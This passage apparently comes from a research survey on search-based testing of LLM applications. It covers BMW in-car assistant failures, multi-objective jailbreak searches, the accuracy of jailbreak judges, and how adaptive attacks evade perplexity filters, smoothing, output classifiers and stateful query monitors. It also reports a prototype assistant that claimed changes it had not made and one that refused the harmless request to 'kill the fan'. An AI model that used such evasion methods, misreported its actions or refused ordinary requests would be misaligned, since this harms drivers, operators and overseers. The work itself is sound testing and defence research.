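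The generator writes new requests, the assistant answers them, and NSGA-II selects 20 survivors. STELLAR also removes near-duplicates, meaning requests with a cosine similarity above 0.8. This saves queries but can also remove useful comparisons. For example, if a request containing "uh" fails, the obvious next test is the same request without "uh", but STELLAR may remove it as a near-duplicate.

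Both navigation objectives measure severity. One candidate may produce a badly worded reply about the right place, and another a well-worded reply about the wrong place. NSGA-II can keep both, so it is a reasonable choice for navigation. SafeQA has only one objective, so NSGA-II does little more there than rank candidates by score.

Sorokin and colleagues didn't test whether Pareto selection works better than a genetic algorithm with one combined score. *TESTNAV* includes such an algorithm as a baseline, with the same population size and crossover and mutation settings, and reports that Pareto selection helps when the front is broad. But it measures how quickly each search finds the whole front, which a single-score search isn't designed to do.

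### More failures than random testing

Each STELLAR run used a population of 20 and lasted two hours for SafeQA and three for navigation. Sorokin and colleagues repeated each run six times, and the study included more than 234,000 tests. They compared STELLAR with random combinations of features and with T-wise, which tries to include every combination of values for any four features. For SafeQA, they also ran ASTRAL.

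STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as the baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average. On SafeQA, the share of its tests that exposed a failure was on average 2.2 times that of the best baseline, ranging from 27% against GPT-5-Chat to 80% against the much smaller Mistral 7B. In the navigation tests, the share ranged from 24% with GPT-5-Chat to 39% with Mistral 7B.

The comparison with random search is the most informative. Random search used the same features and generator as STELLAR, so the difference in results must come from how STELLAR chose feature combinations. ASTRAL beat both random search and T-wise on only two of six models, but it ran without the live web access that its designers considered important.

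T-wise could not have finished its test suite within a run. In the published feature lists, the four largest navigation features have 14, 7, 5 and 5 values. Covering all their combinations would take 2,450 tests before applying constraints, more than twice as many as a run allowed. An unfinished T-wise suite resembles a random sample, which may be why the two baselines performed so similarly.

For BMW's assistant, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all three methods by the assistant's replies, inspected 100 from each group, and identified nine types of failure.

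| Type of failure | Severity | Share found by STELLAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call to the assistant's service fails | high | 91% |
| Assistant mistakes the language | high | 86% |
| Existing place not found | high | 84% |
| Altered word taken for part of a place's name | medium | 83% |
| Recommended place has the wrong rating | medium | 79% |
| Request misunderstood | high | 64% |
| Technical text shown to the driver | high | 60% |
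| Empty reply | medium | 57% |
| Request repeated but no search made | low | 48% |

A BMW expert with seven years of testing experience considered all nine realistic. Earlier testing had revealed most of them, but the mistaken names and the technical text were new to him. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that STELLAR is especially good at finding uncommon failures like these two.

The table supports this only for mistaken names. If STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as each of the two baselines, it would account for 2.5/4.5, or 56%, of every type even if it were no better at finding one type than another. Its share of mistaken names is 83%, well above that level, while its share of technical text is only slightly above it, at 60%.

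The failed service calls are also hard to interpret, because a particular request may have crashed the service or the service may have been down for a few minutes. If harmless requests received the worst possible score during an outage, the search could wrongly favor them as parents.

### The accuracy of the judge

Older chatbot-testing tools compare each reply with a list of expected sentences instead of using a judge. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, point out that these tools struggle when a reply uses unexpected words and rarely test more than one question and answer. STELLAR's judge can handle varied wording, but it also makes mistakes.

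Sorokin and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score. If precision p is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall r is the share of real failures that the judge flags, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

As a safety judge, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from an existing dataset. If its precision and recall were equal, about one in five of the replies it flagged would have been safe, and it would have missed about one in five unsafe ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.80 on yes-or-no judgements, but its graded scores were unreliable. GPT-3.5, which Ugarte and colleagues had found the most accurate judge, scored 0.76.

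As a judge of navigation exchanges, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71. This score is based on only 30 exchanges, rated by ten people at BMW, so each exchange is worth more than three percentage points. The seven candidate judges scored between 0.58 and 0.76, and many of the differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the exchanges to match specified grades, so they may have been clearer examples of good and bad replies than a real assistant produces.

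People found some of the grading difficult too. Agreement among the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for addressing the request and 0.69 for offering a next step, but only 0.43 for directness, which makes up 30% of the response score.

These measurements come from ordinary samples, but the search will tend to collect the judge's mistakes along with real failures, as in Bayesian red teaming. On SafeQA, the same model guides the search and judges the final results, so the final judgment does little to filter out those mistakes. The expert's review of the BMW failures is better evidence because it shows that whole categories of failure were real.

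Clerissi and Micucci plan to measure such errors more directly by inserting known defects into 45 older-style chatbots and checking whether testing tools detect them. They will also run every test five times, since a test that fails once may pass the next time. STELLAR's six runs reduce the effect of chance on the totals, but they don't show which individual failures would happen again.

### Rewarding distance from known failures

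STELLAR tends to return to combinations that have already produced failures. In September 2026, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, introduced STELLAR-D, which adds diversity as another objective. The program keeps an archive of failures and gives each new request x the score

f₃(x) = the smallest embedding distance between x and any request in the archive

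The search maximises this score while minimising the others. Suppose the archive holds a request for an Italian restaurant and one for a museum. A new request at distance 0.1 from the first and 0.7 from the second scores 0.1, because only the nearest neighbour counts. A failure enters the archive only if it is more than 0.2 away from everything already there. Unlike MAP-Elites, STELLAR-D doesn't need a grid of categories.

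The second addition is repopulation, in which the program replaces some of the lowest-ranked requests in each generation with new random combinations of features. For each replacement, a variant called STELLAR-DS draws several combinations and inserts the one farthest from the archive.

With the new objective, a request that the assistant answers perfectly can still survive if it is farther from the archive than every other request, because no other request dominates it. The search therefore uses part of its budget exploring around requests that don't fail.

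The new study added two assistants that control windows, lights, heating and other functions: the open-source CarQA-I and a BMW prototype, CarQA-II. With the three earlier applications, the study covered five systems and 18 combinations of system and language model. Sorokin and colleagues report over one million tests, at about 900 per run. But six runs of every method come to 576 runs, or about 520,000 tests, so the reported total may include preliminary experiments.

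They grouped similar failures into clusters and measured coverage, the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. The table shows the number of failures per two-hour run, averaged over the models, with coverage in brackets.

| System | Random | T-wise | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeQA | 77 (65%) | 83 (61%) | 207 (50%) | 115 (60%) | 120 (58%) |
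| NaviQA-I | 50 (82%) | 48 (85%) | 136 (75%) | 89 (84%) | 91 (86%) |
| NaviQA-II | 125 (94%) | 122 (94%) | 196 (94%) | 143 (98%) | 147 (99%) |
| CarQA-I | 25 (54%) | 57 (28%) | 90 (47%) | 56 (47%) | 50 (50%) |

STELLAR-DS found roughly 25% to 45% fewer failures than STELLAR on these four systems but covered more clusters on all of them. The gain in coverage was largest on NaviQA-I, at 11 percentage points. On CarQA-II, coverage was between 95% and 96% for every method, and search hardly helped, with STELLAR-D averaging 149 failures and STELLAR-DS 147, compared with 144 for random testing.

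Sorokin and colleagues are too generous in concluding that diversified search (STELLAR-D) detects failures at a rate comparable to STELLAR's. They also report no significant difference between the two on SafeQA. But against one model, DeepSeek-V2, STELLAR averaged 412 failures per run and STELLAR-D averaged 230, with standard deviations of about 50 and 11. Six runs are enough to show a difference that large.

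Random testing matches STELLAR-DS on variety, with both averaging 78% coverage over the five systems. For navigation, STELLAR-DS is clearly the better choice because it finds more failures and has higher coverage than random testing on both assistants. On SafeQA and CarQA-I, STELLAR-DS finds more failures but has lower coverage, so the choice depends on which matters more to the tester.

To calculate these coverage figures, Sorokin and colleagues drew as many failures from each method as the least productive method in that comparison had found. This allows a fair comparison of how varied equal-sized samples of failures are. It also corrects a weakness of the first study, where STELLAR could cover more clusters by finding more failures. In that study, STELLAR's coverage for BMW's navigation assistant was 99%, against 96% for random testing. In the new study, both reached 94%, although the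 models and the clustering method had also changed.

But a tester keeps every failure that a run finds. If two methods have equal coverage per sample, the one that finds twice as many failures may reveal more rare types in total. STELLAR-DS may therefore be more useful than its tie with random testing suggests, but the study doesn't include coverage for complete runs.

### What counts as a failure?

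All these numbers depend on the definition of failure. Under the navigation formula, an assistant that recommends exactly the right restaurant still fails if its reply is somewhat wordy and offers no next step, because the response score is then 0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70. A driver would probably call that reply a success. BMW may reasonably want to know about such replies, but a count that combines them with wrong destinations is a poor measure of how often the assistant fails to give drivers what they need.

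The published examples from BMW's car-control prototype show a different problem, which is that a test request can leave out a necessary word. In these tests, a language model writes a request meant to put the car in a particular state, and a program compares the intended state with the actual one. In one failure, the request was "Turn the headlights and the reading light in front left and rear left." It omitted the intended word "on", and the prototype left the lights off. A sensible assistant might infer the missing word from the fact that the lights were off, or it might ask.

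Sorokin and colleagues also count unnecessary questions from the assistant as failures. When asked to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", the prototype asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C. The researchers classify this question as unnecessary, but it seems sensible because the request could mean lowering the temperature by 25 degrees or to 25 degrees.

In another example, the prototype closes the windows and switches off the headlights, supposedly without being asked. The same reply appears under a different type of failure with the full request, in which the driver complains that the windows are wide open and the headlights are "blaring", and wants the assistant to get on with it. Most people would take that as a request to deal with both. The second description also says that the headlights didn't change, which contradicts the first.

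Other examples are convincing. The prototype refused to "kill the fan", presumably because a safety filter reacted to the verb. It often carried out only part of a request for several changes. It also reported changes that it hadn't made, so a driver could reasonably but wrongly believe that the headlights were off.

The published judge instructions for SafeQA classify refusals as safe and other replies as unsafe. This is accurate only if every test request should be refused. One of ASTRAL's examples is a request for ways to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse, and one of STELLAR-D's is a question about the psychological effects of adult content. A helpful answer to either could be harmless, but a judge that followed the instructions literally would record a failure. Failure rates on SafeQA may therefore partly measure how readily a model answers questions on sensitive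 subjects.

Invalid requests add to the uncertainty. If 6.5% of generated navigation requests are invalid and all of them lead to recorded failures, they would account for about a quarter of GPT-5-Chat's 24% failure rate. Most invalid requests may not cause recorded failures, but the search favours those that do. For example, if a request leaves out the required rating, the assistant seems to have ignored it.

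### What the features leave out

A search over features can only combine features that someone has listed. STELLAR sends text, so it doesn't test accents, road noise or a passenger talking over the driver. Homophones imitate one kind of speech recognition error, but Sorokin and colleagues deliberately left out real speech to separate dialogue errors from recognition errors, although the full product has to handle both.

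Some failures turn up even though none of the listed features describes them. None of the navigation features concerns language, but one altered request, "Schau me please a bar", made BMW's assistant answer in German. Such accidental discoveries are useful, but the search can't easily build on them because no feature represents what caused the failure.

STELLAR's most important omission is probably multi-turn conversation. Each test consists of one request and one reply, while a driver might reject the first restaurant, ask for something cheaper and then add a stop for petrol. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) presents a framework for testing such conversations. A language model plays the driver, and another component supplies strategies designed to cause particular failures. The framework records when the driver introduces each task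 and when the assistant completes it, and the judge assesses each exchange in the context of the earlier ones.

The features also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. STELLAR treats a common request for a café and a rare combination of cuisine, payment method and slang as equally worth testing. This helps it find unusual faults, but a 24% failure rate in a search is not an estimate of how often customers get a bad answer.

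### BMW testing its own assistant

BMW employs three of STELLAR's four authors, helped fund both studies, and supplied two of the five systems. Its staff rated the replies used to check the navigation judge, and its experts helped choose the qualities the judge grades, the weight of each quality, and the constraints. The second paper nevertheless declares no conflict of interest.

The results don't seem biased in BMW's favor. Random testing found 125 failures per run in BMW's navigation assistant and 50 in the open-source one, though the two use different data and the BMW system does more. The papers also describe BMW's failures in detail and rate several types as severe. Bias in favor of the testing method is more likely, since its inventors chose the baselines and have an interest in beating them. STELLAR's advantage over random testing was smaller on the BMW systems. It found about 1.6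 times as many failures as random testing on NaviQA-II, compared with 2.7 times on NaviQA-I.

BMW's involvement also gave Sorokin and colleagues access to the prototype and a way to learn which failures were new to its testers. They have published their code and results, so other researchers can repeat the work on the open-source systems, but they can't independently check the results for the BMW systems.

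The *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) let outside teams use their own tools to test two assistants that answer questions about a car, one open-source and one supplied by BMW. They aimed to find cases where an assistant failed to pass on accurate safety information, which is a narrower and more serious failure than a wordy restaurant recommendation.

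## Searching for failures of safety training

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. A program can check an in-car assistant's restaurant recommendation against the restaurant's record, but there is no such record for checking whether an answer is harmful. Because a search produces thousands of answers, another program usually judges them.

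### Replies that neither refuse nor help

The simplest objective for such a search is a reply that isn't a refusal, but this is a poor objective because such a reply can still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack whose inventors had reported 43% success against GPT-4. Their published example ended where GPT-4 seemed to be giving dangerous instructions. Souly and colleagues read complete replies and found most of them vacuous or incoherent.

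Two experiments with 37 attacks tested whether attacks damage the answers they obtain. The first sent the altered requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that any drop in quality had to come from the attack and not from reluctance to answer. The second applied the same alterations to harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. A search that only tries to avoid refusals may therefore drift towards useless replies.

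### Harmful and on the subject

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BlackDAN*, added a second objective to keep the reply on the subject. For a harmful request Q and the victim's reply R, their search maximises

f₁ = log P(unsafe | R) and f₂ = cos(e_Q, e_R)

The probability in f₁ comes from the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. The vectors in f₂ are the embeddings of the request and the reply. Both scores need only the text of the reply, so response-only access is enough. NSGA-II selects the prompts.

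Suppose somebody asks the museum's chatbot for help forging tickets, and four prompts get four different replies. The scores are invented, and the table shows the probability instead of its logarithm, which gives the same order.

| Reply | Probability of "unsafe" | Similarity to the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refusal that repeats the request | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Abuse of museum visitors | 0.90 | 0.20 |
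| An eager promise to help, with no details | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Usable instructions | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A search that maximized only the unsafe score would pick the abusive reply. With both objectives, all four replies stay on the front, including the instructions, because none dominates another. The refusal stays because it uses the same words as the request. Wang and colleagues write that they select the replies with higher similarity, but in this example that rule would pick the refusal unless they also required a minimum unsafe score.

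The paper's abstract lists stealthiness as a further objective, but the paper defines no fitness function for it. *EvoJail* (March 2026), another multi-objective search for jailbreaks, includes a fluency term, but that term scores the model's response, not the prompt.

### What the second objective added

Wang and colleagues tested their search on the 520 requests in AdvBench. With the unsafe score alone, it succeeded on 93.1% of them against Llama 2 7B, in about two minutes per request. GCG, an attack that uses gradients, reached 45.3% in about 15 minutes. With both objectives, the search succeeded on 95.4%.

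The experiments used two rules to decide whether an attack succeeded. Under the phrase rule, it succeeds if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Under the other rule, GPT-4 grades how far the reply violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and the attack succeeds if the grade is at least 5 out of 10. The table compares the two-objective search with PAIR.

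| Victim | BlackDAN, phrase rule | BlackDAN, GPT-4 grade | PAIR, phrase rule | PAIR, GPT-4 grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.4% | 93.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 97.5% | 96.0% | 62.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 44.8% | 51.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% |

The phrase rule and the grading give nearly the same results on the small open models but not on GPT-4, where at least 43% of all replies passed the phrase rule and failed the grading. Wang and colleagues claim the highest scores on both measures for every model, but PAIR scored slightly higher on GPT-4 under the grading.

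The second objective contributed little to the result on Llama 2. The rise from 93.1% to 95.4% amounts to 12 more requests out of 520, which could be chance. A change to the first objective mattered more. When Llama Guard 2 saw the request together with the reply, instead of the reply alone, the success rate of the single-objective search rose from 80.4% to 93.1%. (The same change lowered it from 72.1% to 60.1% when Wang and colleagues sent the prompts to Llama 3 8B.)

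The results on AquilaChat and Vicuna don't show whether the second objective helps. On AquilaChat, the single-objective search already succeeded on all but one request (99.8%). On Vicuna, it scored 99.2%, higher than the two-objective search, but it used prompts found on Llama 2, so the two figures aren't comparable. However, the paper reports clear gains from the second objective on two models that also process images, with many success rates reaching 100%.

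None of these comparisons tests whether the second objective kept replies relevant, as intended. They seem to use the phrase rule, which a reply on any topic can pass. The GPT-4 grades might have shown a difference, but Wang and colleagues report them only for the two-objective search.

Several victims also had no safety training to overcome. OpenAI trained GPT-2-XL, from 2019, to continue text, not to refuse requests, so nearly anything it writes passes the phrase rule. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as one of the more vulnerable models. Minitron-8B-Base is also a base model. It is unclear whether they attacked the base or chat version of Llama 2, because the list of victims has the base model's name and a table of results has the chat model's.

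### Four objectives, one of them tested

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, which appeared in October, define four objectives: success, transfer between system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model), few words typical of attacks, and a short prompt. Let σ be 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. For an attack x, n requests t and m system prompts e,

success = (1/n) Σₜ maxₑ σ(x, t, e) and transfer = (1/nm) Σₜ Σₑ σ(x, t, e)

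An attack that works on every request under one of three system prompts, and never under the other two, has a success score of 1 and a transfer score of 1/3. The two scores are always equal when there is only one system prompt, as in the experiments. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that they tested only the success objective and report no Pareto front.

They claim 100% success on 36 models, including GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a sample of 211 requests spread over five models, the search needed a median of 24 queries. These are their own figures, and they attach a warning. The judge that guides the search also decides what counts as a success, and the search stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply. The 100% therefore means that the judge accepted some reply to every request before the budget ran out. (RainbowPlus at least used a larger version of its judge for the final grading.)

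### How well judges agree with people

To check the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 and took the median. The replies came from 17 attacks on four models. The table shows how far each judge overrated the replies on average, and how well its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 agreed with people's.

| Judge | Average overrating | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
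| Phrase rule | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, large model with a rubric | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Ranking attacks by the phrase rule would have been less accurate than ranking them at random. PAIR's judge is better but still counts too many attacks as successful. Its instructions resemble those used to produce BlackDAN's GPT-4 grade, so the 28% on GPT-4 may also be too high.

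StrongREJECT is Souly and colleagues' own judge. It asks a language model whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing, and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the average of two ratings, one for how specific the reply is and one for how convincing it is, each rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A reply rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. A smooth but empty reply can get full marks under the phrase rule, but not under this scoring.

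*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two other sets of human-labelled replies. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, did better on both, at 92.3% and 95.2%. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless replies in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The developers of JADES compiled the first set, but the developers of a rival judge compiled the second, so JADES's lead doesn't seem to depend on being tested on its own developers' data.

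A judge can agree with people on most replies even when many of the attacks it counts as successful actually failed. In Mu's second set, people found only 73 of 330 replies harmful. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but 35% of those it flagged as harmful were harmless.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies. Gao's figures imply that people found 45% of the replies harmful. The attack success rate would have been 53% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% according to three small language models prompted to act as judges. Better instructions might have helped the small models, and the replies came from a set made to validate the HarmBench classifier, which may make that classifier look more accurate than it is. Still, a paper's headline figure could range from 3% to 53% for the same replies,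 depending on the judge.

If the judge's errors are known, a researcher can correct for them:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

The HarmBench classifier has a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so the correction brings 53% back to 45%. Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying by precision alone, for judges that flag too much, but this increases the error for a judge that misses most of the harm. Either correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new replies as on those used to measure it, which is unlikely after a search.

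### How small errors add up over many tries

Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer, and that the judge wrongly flags a share q of its replies. The search makes up to N tries per request and stops when the judge accepts a reply. If the judge's errors are independent, the reported success rate is

1 − (1 − q)^N

The table shows the result for three values of q. The 5.8% is JADES's rate on Mu's first set. The 23% is the phrase rule's rate on 100 expert-labelled prompts and replies, as reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The 1% stands for a better judge than either.

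| Harmless replies flagged | 1 try | 10 tries | 24 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 21% | 63% |
| 5.8% | 6% | 45% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 23% | 23% | 93% | 99.8% | 100% |

With 24 tries per request, the median in REPRO's sample, the most accurate judge in Mu's comparison would report 76% success against a model that never fails. Suppose instead that attacks can succeed on 20 of 100 requests and that the search reports success on all 20. It would also report false alarms on 61 of the other 80, so the reported success rate would be 81% and the true rate at most 20%. The search may miss some of the 20 real failures, because a false alarm can end the search for a request before it finds one.

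The 76% depends on the strong assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent across tries. If the judge made its mistakes on the same few requests every time, more tries would add none, and the figure would fall to 5.8%. The figure could also be too high because plain refusals are easier to grade than the replies in these test sets. However, a search tends to favour replies that its judge overrates, as in Bayesian red teaming.

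Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured the effect on real attacks. They ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The same judge had shown almost no bias when its makers tested it. One likely reason for the difference is that Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, sends up to 10,000 variations of a request, so even a judge that rarely errs will flag many harmless replies.

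In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

They also tried four other judges on a sample of the flagged replies, half harmful and half harmless. These judges were right only slightly more than half the time, which explains the paper's title. This is compatible with the accuracy of around 90% that Mu found for the better judges, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the sample, and the sample left out the many refusals that any judge would classify correctly.

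So far, the evidence that false alarms accumulate over many tries is stronger than the evidence that searches learn to exploit a particular judge. One of the five attacks uses a judge's score to guide its search, which should make such exploitation more likely. As the attacks progressed, people did not rate the replies as more harmful, but the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. The data include only replies that had already passed one judge, so much of any rise would not be visible.

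Adding a second judge for the final count has limited benefit because judges share mistakes. When all the other judges got a reply wrong, the remaining judge was typically right only about a quarter of the time. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten of them would include at least one real failure 92% of the time. But for a request that the victim never answers, all ten would be false alarms, so somebody still has to read them. Judges may do even worse on defended models, which this study didn't include.

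### When success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that success rates can be compared only if they refer to the same quantity and the measurements of it are valid. One of its examples is a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

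They then sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, without any attack, and collected 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had scored 88% on this model, with about 50 tries and a different judge. An attack that gets many tries should therefore have to beat repeating the request without an attack. However, collecting 50 replies also gives the judge more chances to count a harmless reply as a success, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the model gave a harmful answer.

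Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful, so a high success rate on those is weak evidence about a model's safety. One request was about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two.

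Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, a judge can make two equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

reported rate = α · (share of harmful replies flagged) + (1 − α) · (share of harmless replies flagged)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 0.5 for both models and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge flags 76% of the harmful and 16% of the harmless replies from model A, but 90% and 30% of those from model B, the reported success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. The judge's overall accuracy would not show that this difference is false, because it is the same for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the judge's errors separately for each victim and each attack.

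## How defences fare when the attack is adapted to them

Most defences against black-box search interfere with one of its objectives. For example, a filter for strange text targets fluency, and a check for similar queries targets the query budget. An attacker who knows about a defence can add it to the search as another objective or limit. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and defences usually perform much worse against it than in the tests their inventors published.

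### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects messages whose perplexity under a language model is above a threshold. It targets attacks such as GCG, whose prompts contain strings of unrelated tokens.

Suppose the museum's chatbot rejects anything above 1,000. A visitor asks whether a painting is on display and gives its Georgian title in Latin letters. The message has 12 tokens. Four belong to ordinary words, with a probability of 1/20 each, and eight belong to the title, with a probability of 1/10,000 each. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, so

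perplexity = (20⁴ × 10,000⁸)^(1/12) ≈ 1,260

and the filter rejects a harmless question. If the visitor adds 48 ordinary tokens, the perplexity drops to about 46 and the message passes. An attack string could pass in the same way, so *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) also tested a windowed filter, which scores short stretches of text separately. A ten-token window containing the whole title has a perplexity of about 2,900, so this filter would reject both messages.

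False alarms of this kind are common. In *Baseline Defenses*, the filter flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely causes.

Fluent attacks pass perplexity filters because they have lower perplexity than ordinary messages. The attack strings in *AutoDAN* (2023) had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter had to reject more than 90% of harmless prompts. AutoDAN uses gradients, but black-box searches that have a language model write the candidates also tend to produce fluent text.

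An attacker can also make an existing attack more fluent. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), perplexity perfectly separated the original attack strings from natural prompts, but the adapted strings had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts. A windowed filter is harder to evade. In *Baseline Defenses*, attacks that gave perplexity a small weight almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and a larger weight made the attacks ineffective. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later set a windowed filter to accept 99.9% of harmless text, and an adapted search with score access still succeeded against a safety-trained model. The looser threshold may explain part of the difference.

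### Random changes and rewording

Nonsense strings and word-swapping attacks depend on exact wording, which a defender can disturb. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a message, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the victim model's replies. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), SmoothLLM cut the GCG attack's success rate to below 1%.

If an attack has a 20% chance of working on each altered copy of a prompt, it works on at least six of ten copies only 0.6% of the time. But a fluent request with a misleading cover story doesn't depend on individual letters. If it has a 90% chance of working on each copy, it works on at least six of ten 99.8% of the time.

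Paraphrasing has the same limitation. A language model restates each message before it reaches the victim, which removes the attacker's choice of synonyms but keeps the meaning, including the cover story.

SmoothLLM and paraphrasing also affect ordinary users. Running SmoothLLM on ten copies of a prompt takes about ten times as much computation. If it changes each character with a probability of 10%, a six-letter word stays intact 53% of the time. Paraphrasing spoils any task that depends on exact wording, such as proofreading.

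### Training, output checks and length limits

Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse attacks that have already worked. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, it stopped nearly all similar prompts with little loss of helpfulness, but 39% of the prompts from a new search still worked. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists this overfitting to known attacks as the method's main weakness.

An output classifier acts on severity by blocking replies that look harmful, so the wording of the attack matters less. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), fluent attack strings had an advantage against a perplexity filter but lost it when Llama Guard 3 checked the replies.

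The strongest result for output checks comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), in which an adaptive attacker tried to make chatbots leak information. Output filtering stopped all 15,000 attacks, while the best defences that relied on the model's own judgement failed after 247 to 277 rounds. However, leaks are easier to detect than harm, because a program given the secret can search the reply for it. A harm classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes as the judges in the previous section.

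A classifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 110 harmless replies for every harmful one.

Searches that try to overload a service look for inputs that produce long replies, so a limit on reply length directly restricts what they can achieve. Attackers can't get around the limit by rewording their inputs, because it depends only on the reply's length, but they can send more requests. A strict limit also cuts off legitimate long replies, such as the United Nations translations.

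### Detecting similar queries

A search usually sends many slightly different versions of the same input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to detect this. The program turns each query x into a vector H(x) and looks for an earlier query xᵢ with

distance( H(x), H(xᵢ) ) ≤ τ

where τ is the threshold. The original version keeps a history for each account and bans accounts that send too many similar queries. A later system, Blacklight, compares queries from all accounts and rejects those that match. It cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

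Blacklight's inventors also considered an attacker who waits for the system to clear its history each day. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports their estimate that the fastest successful attack would then take about three years. That is roughly 1,100 days, which seems to allow about one useful query a day. An attacker whose queries don't resemble each other doesn't need to wait. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already described attacks that disguise the similarity between queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports evading Blacklight with a modified version of an older attack.

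Better monitors can still help. In *MalProtect* (2023), a query attack on malware detectors usually succeeded more than 60% of the time against earlier monitors, but at most about 18% of the time against the paper's new monitor.

These results come mainly from images and malware. Ordinary images, such as stills from a security camera, can also resemble each other. The problem is worse for chatbots. For example, thousands of visitors will ask a museum's chatbot when the museum opens on Sunday. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, a user who sends 600 a month has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm that month. Some searches, such as STELLAR, avoid near-duplicate queries anyway.

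### Why tests on old attacks mislead

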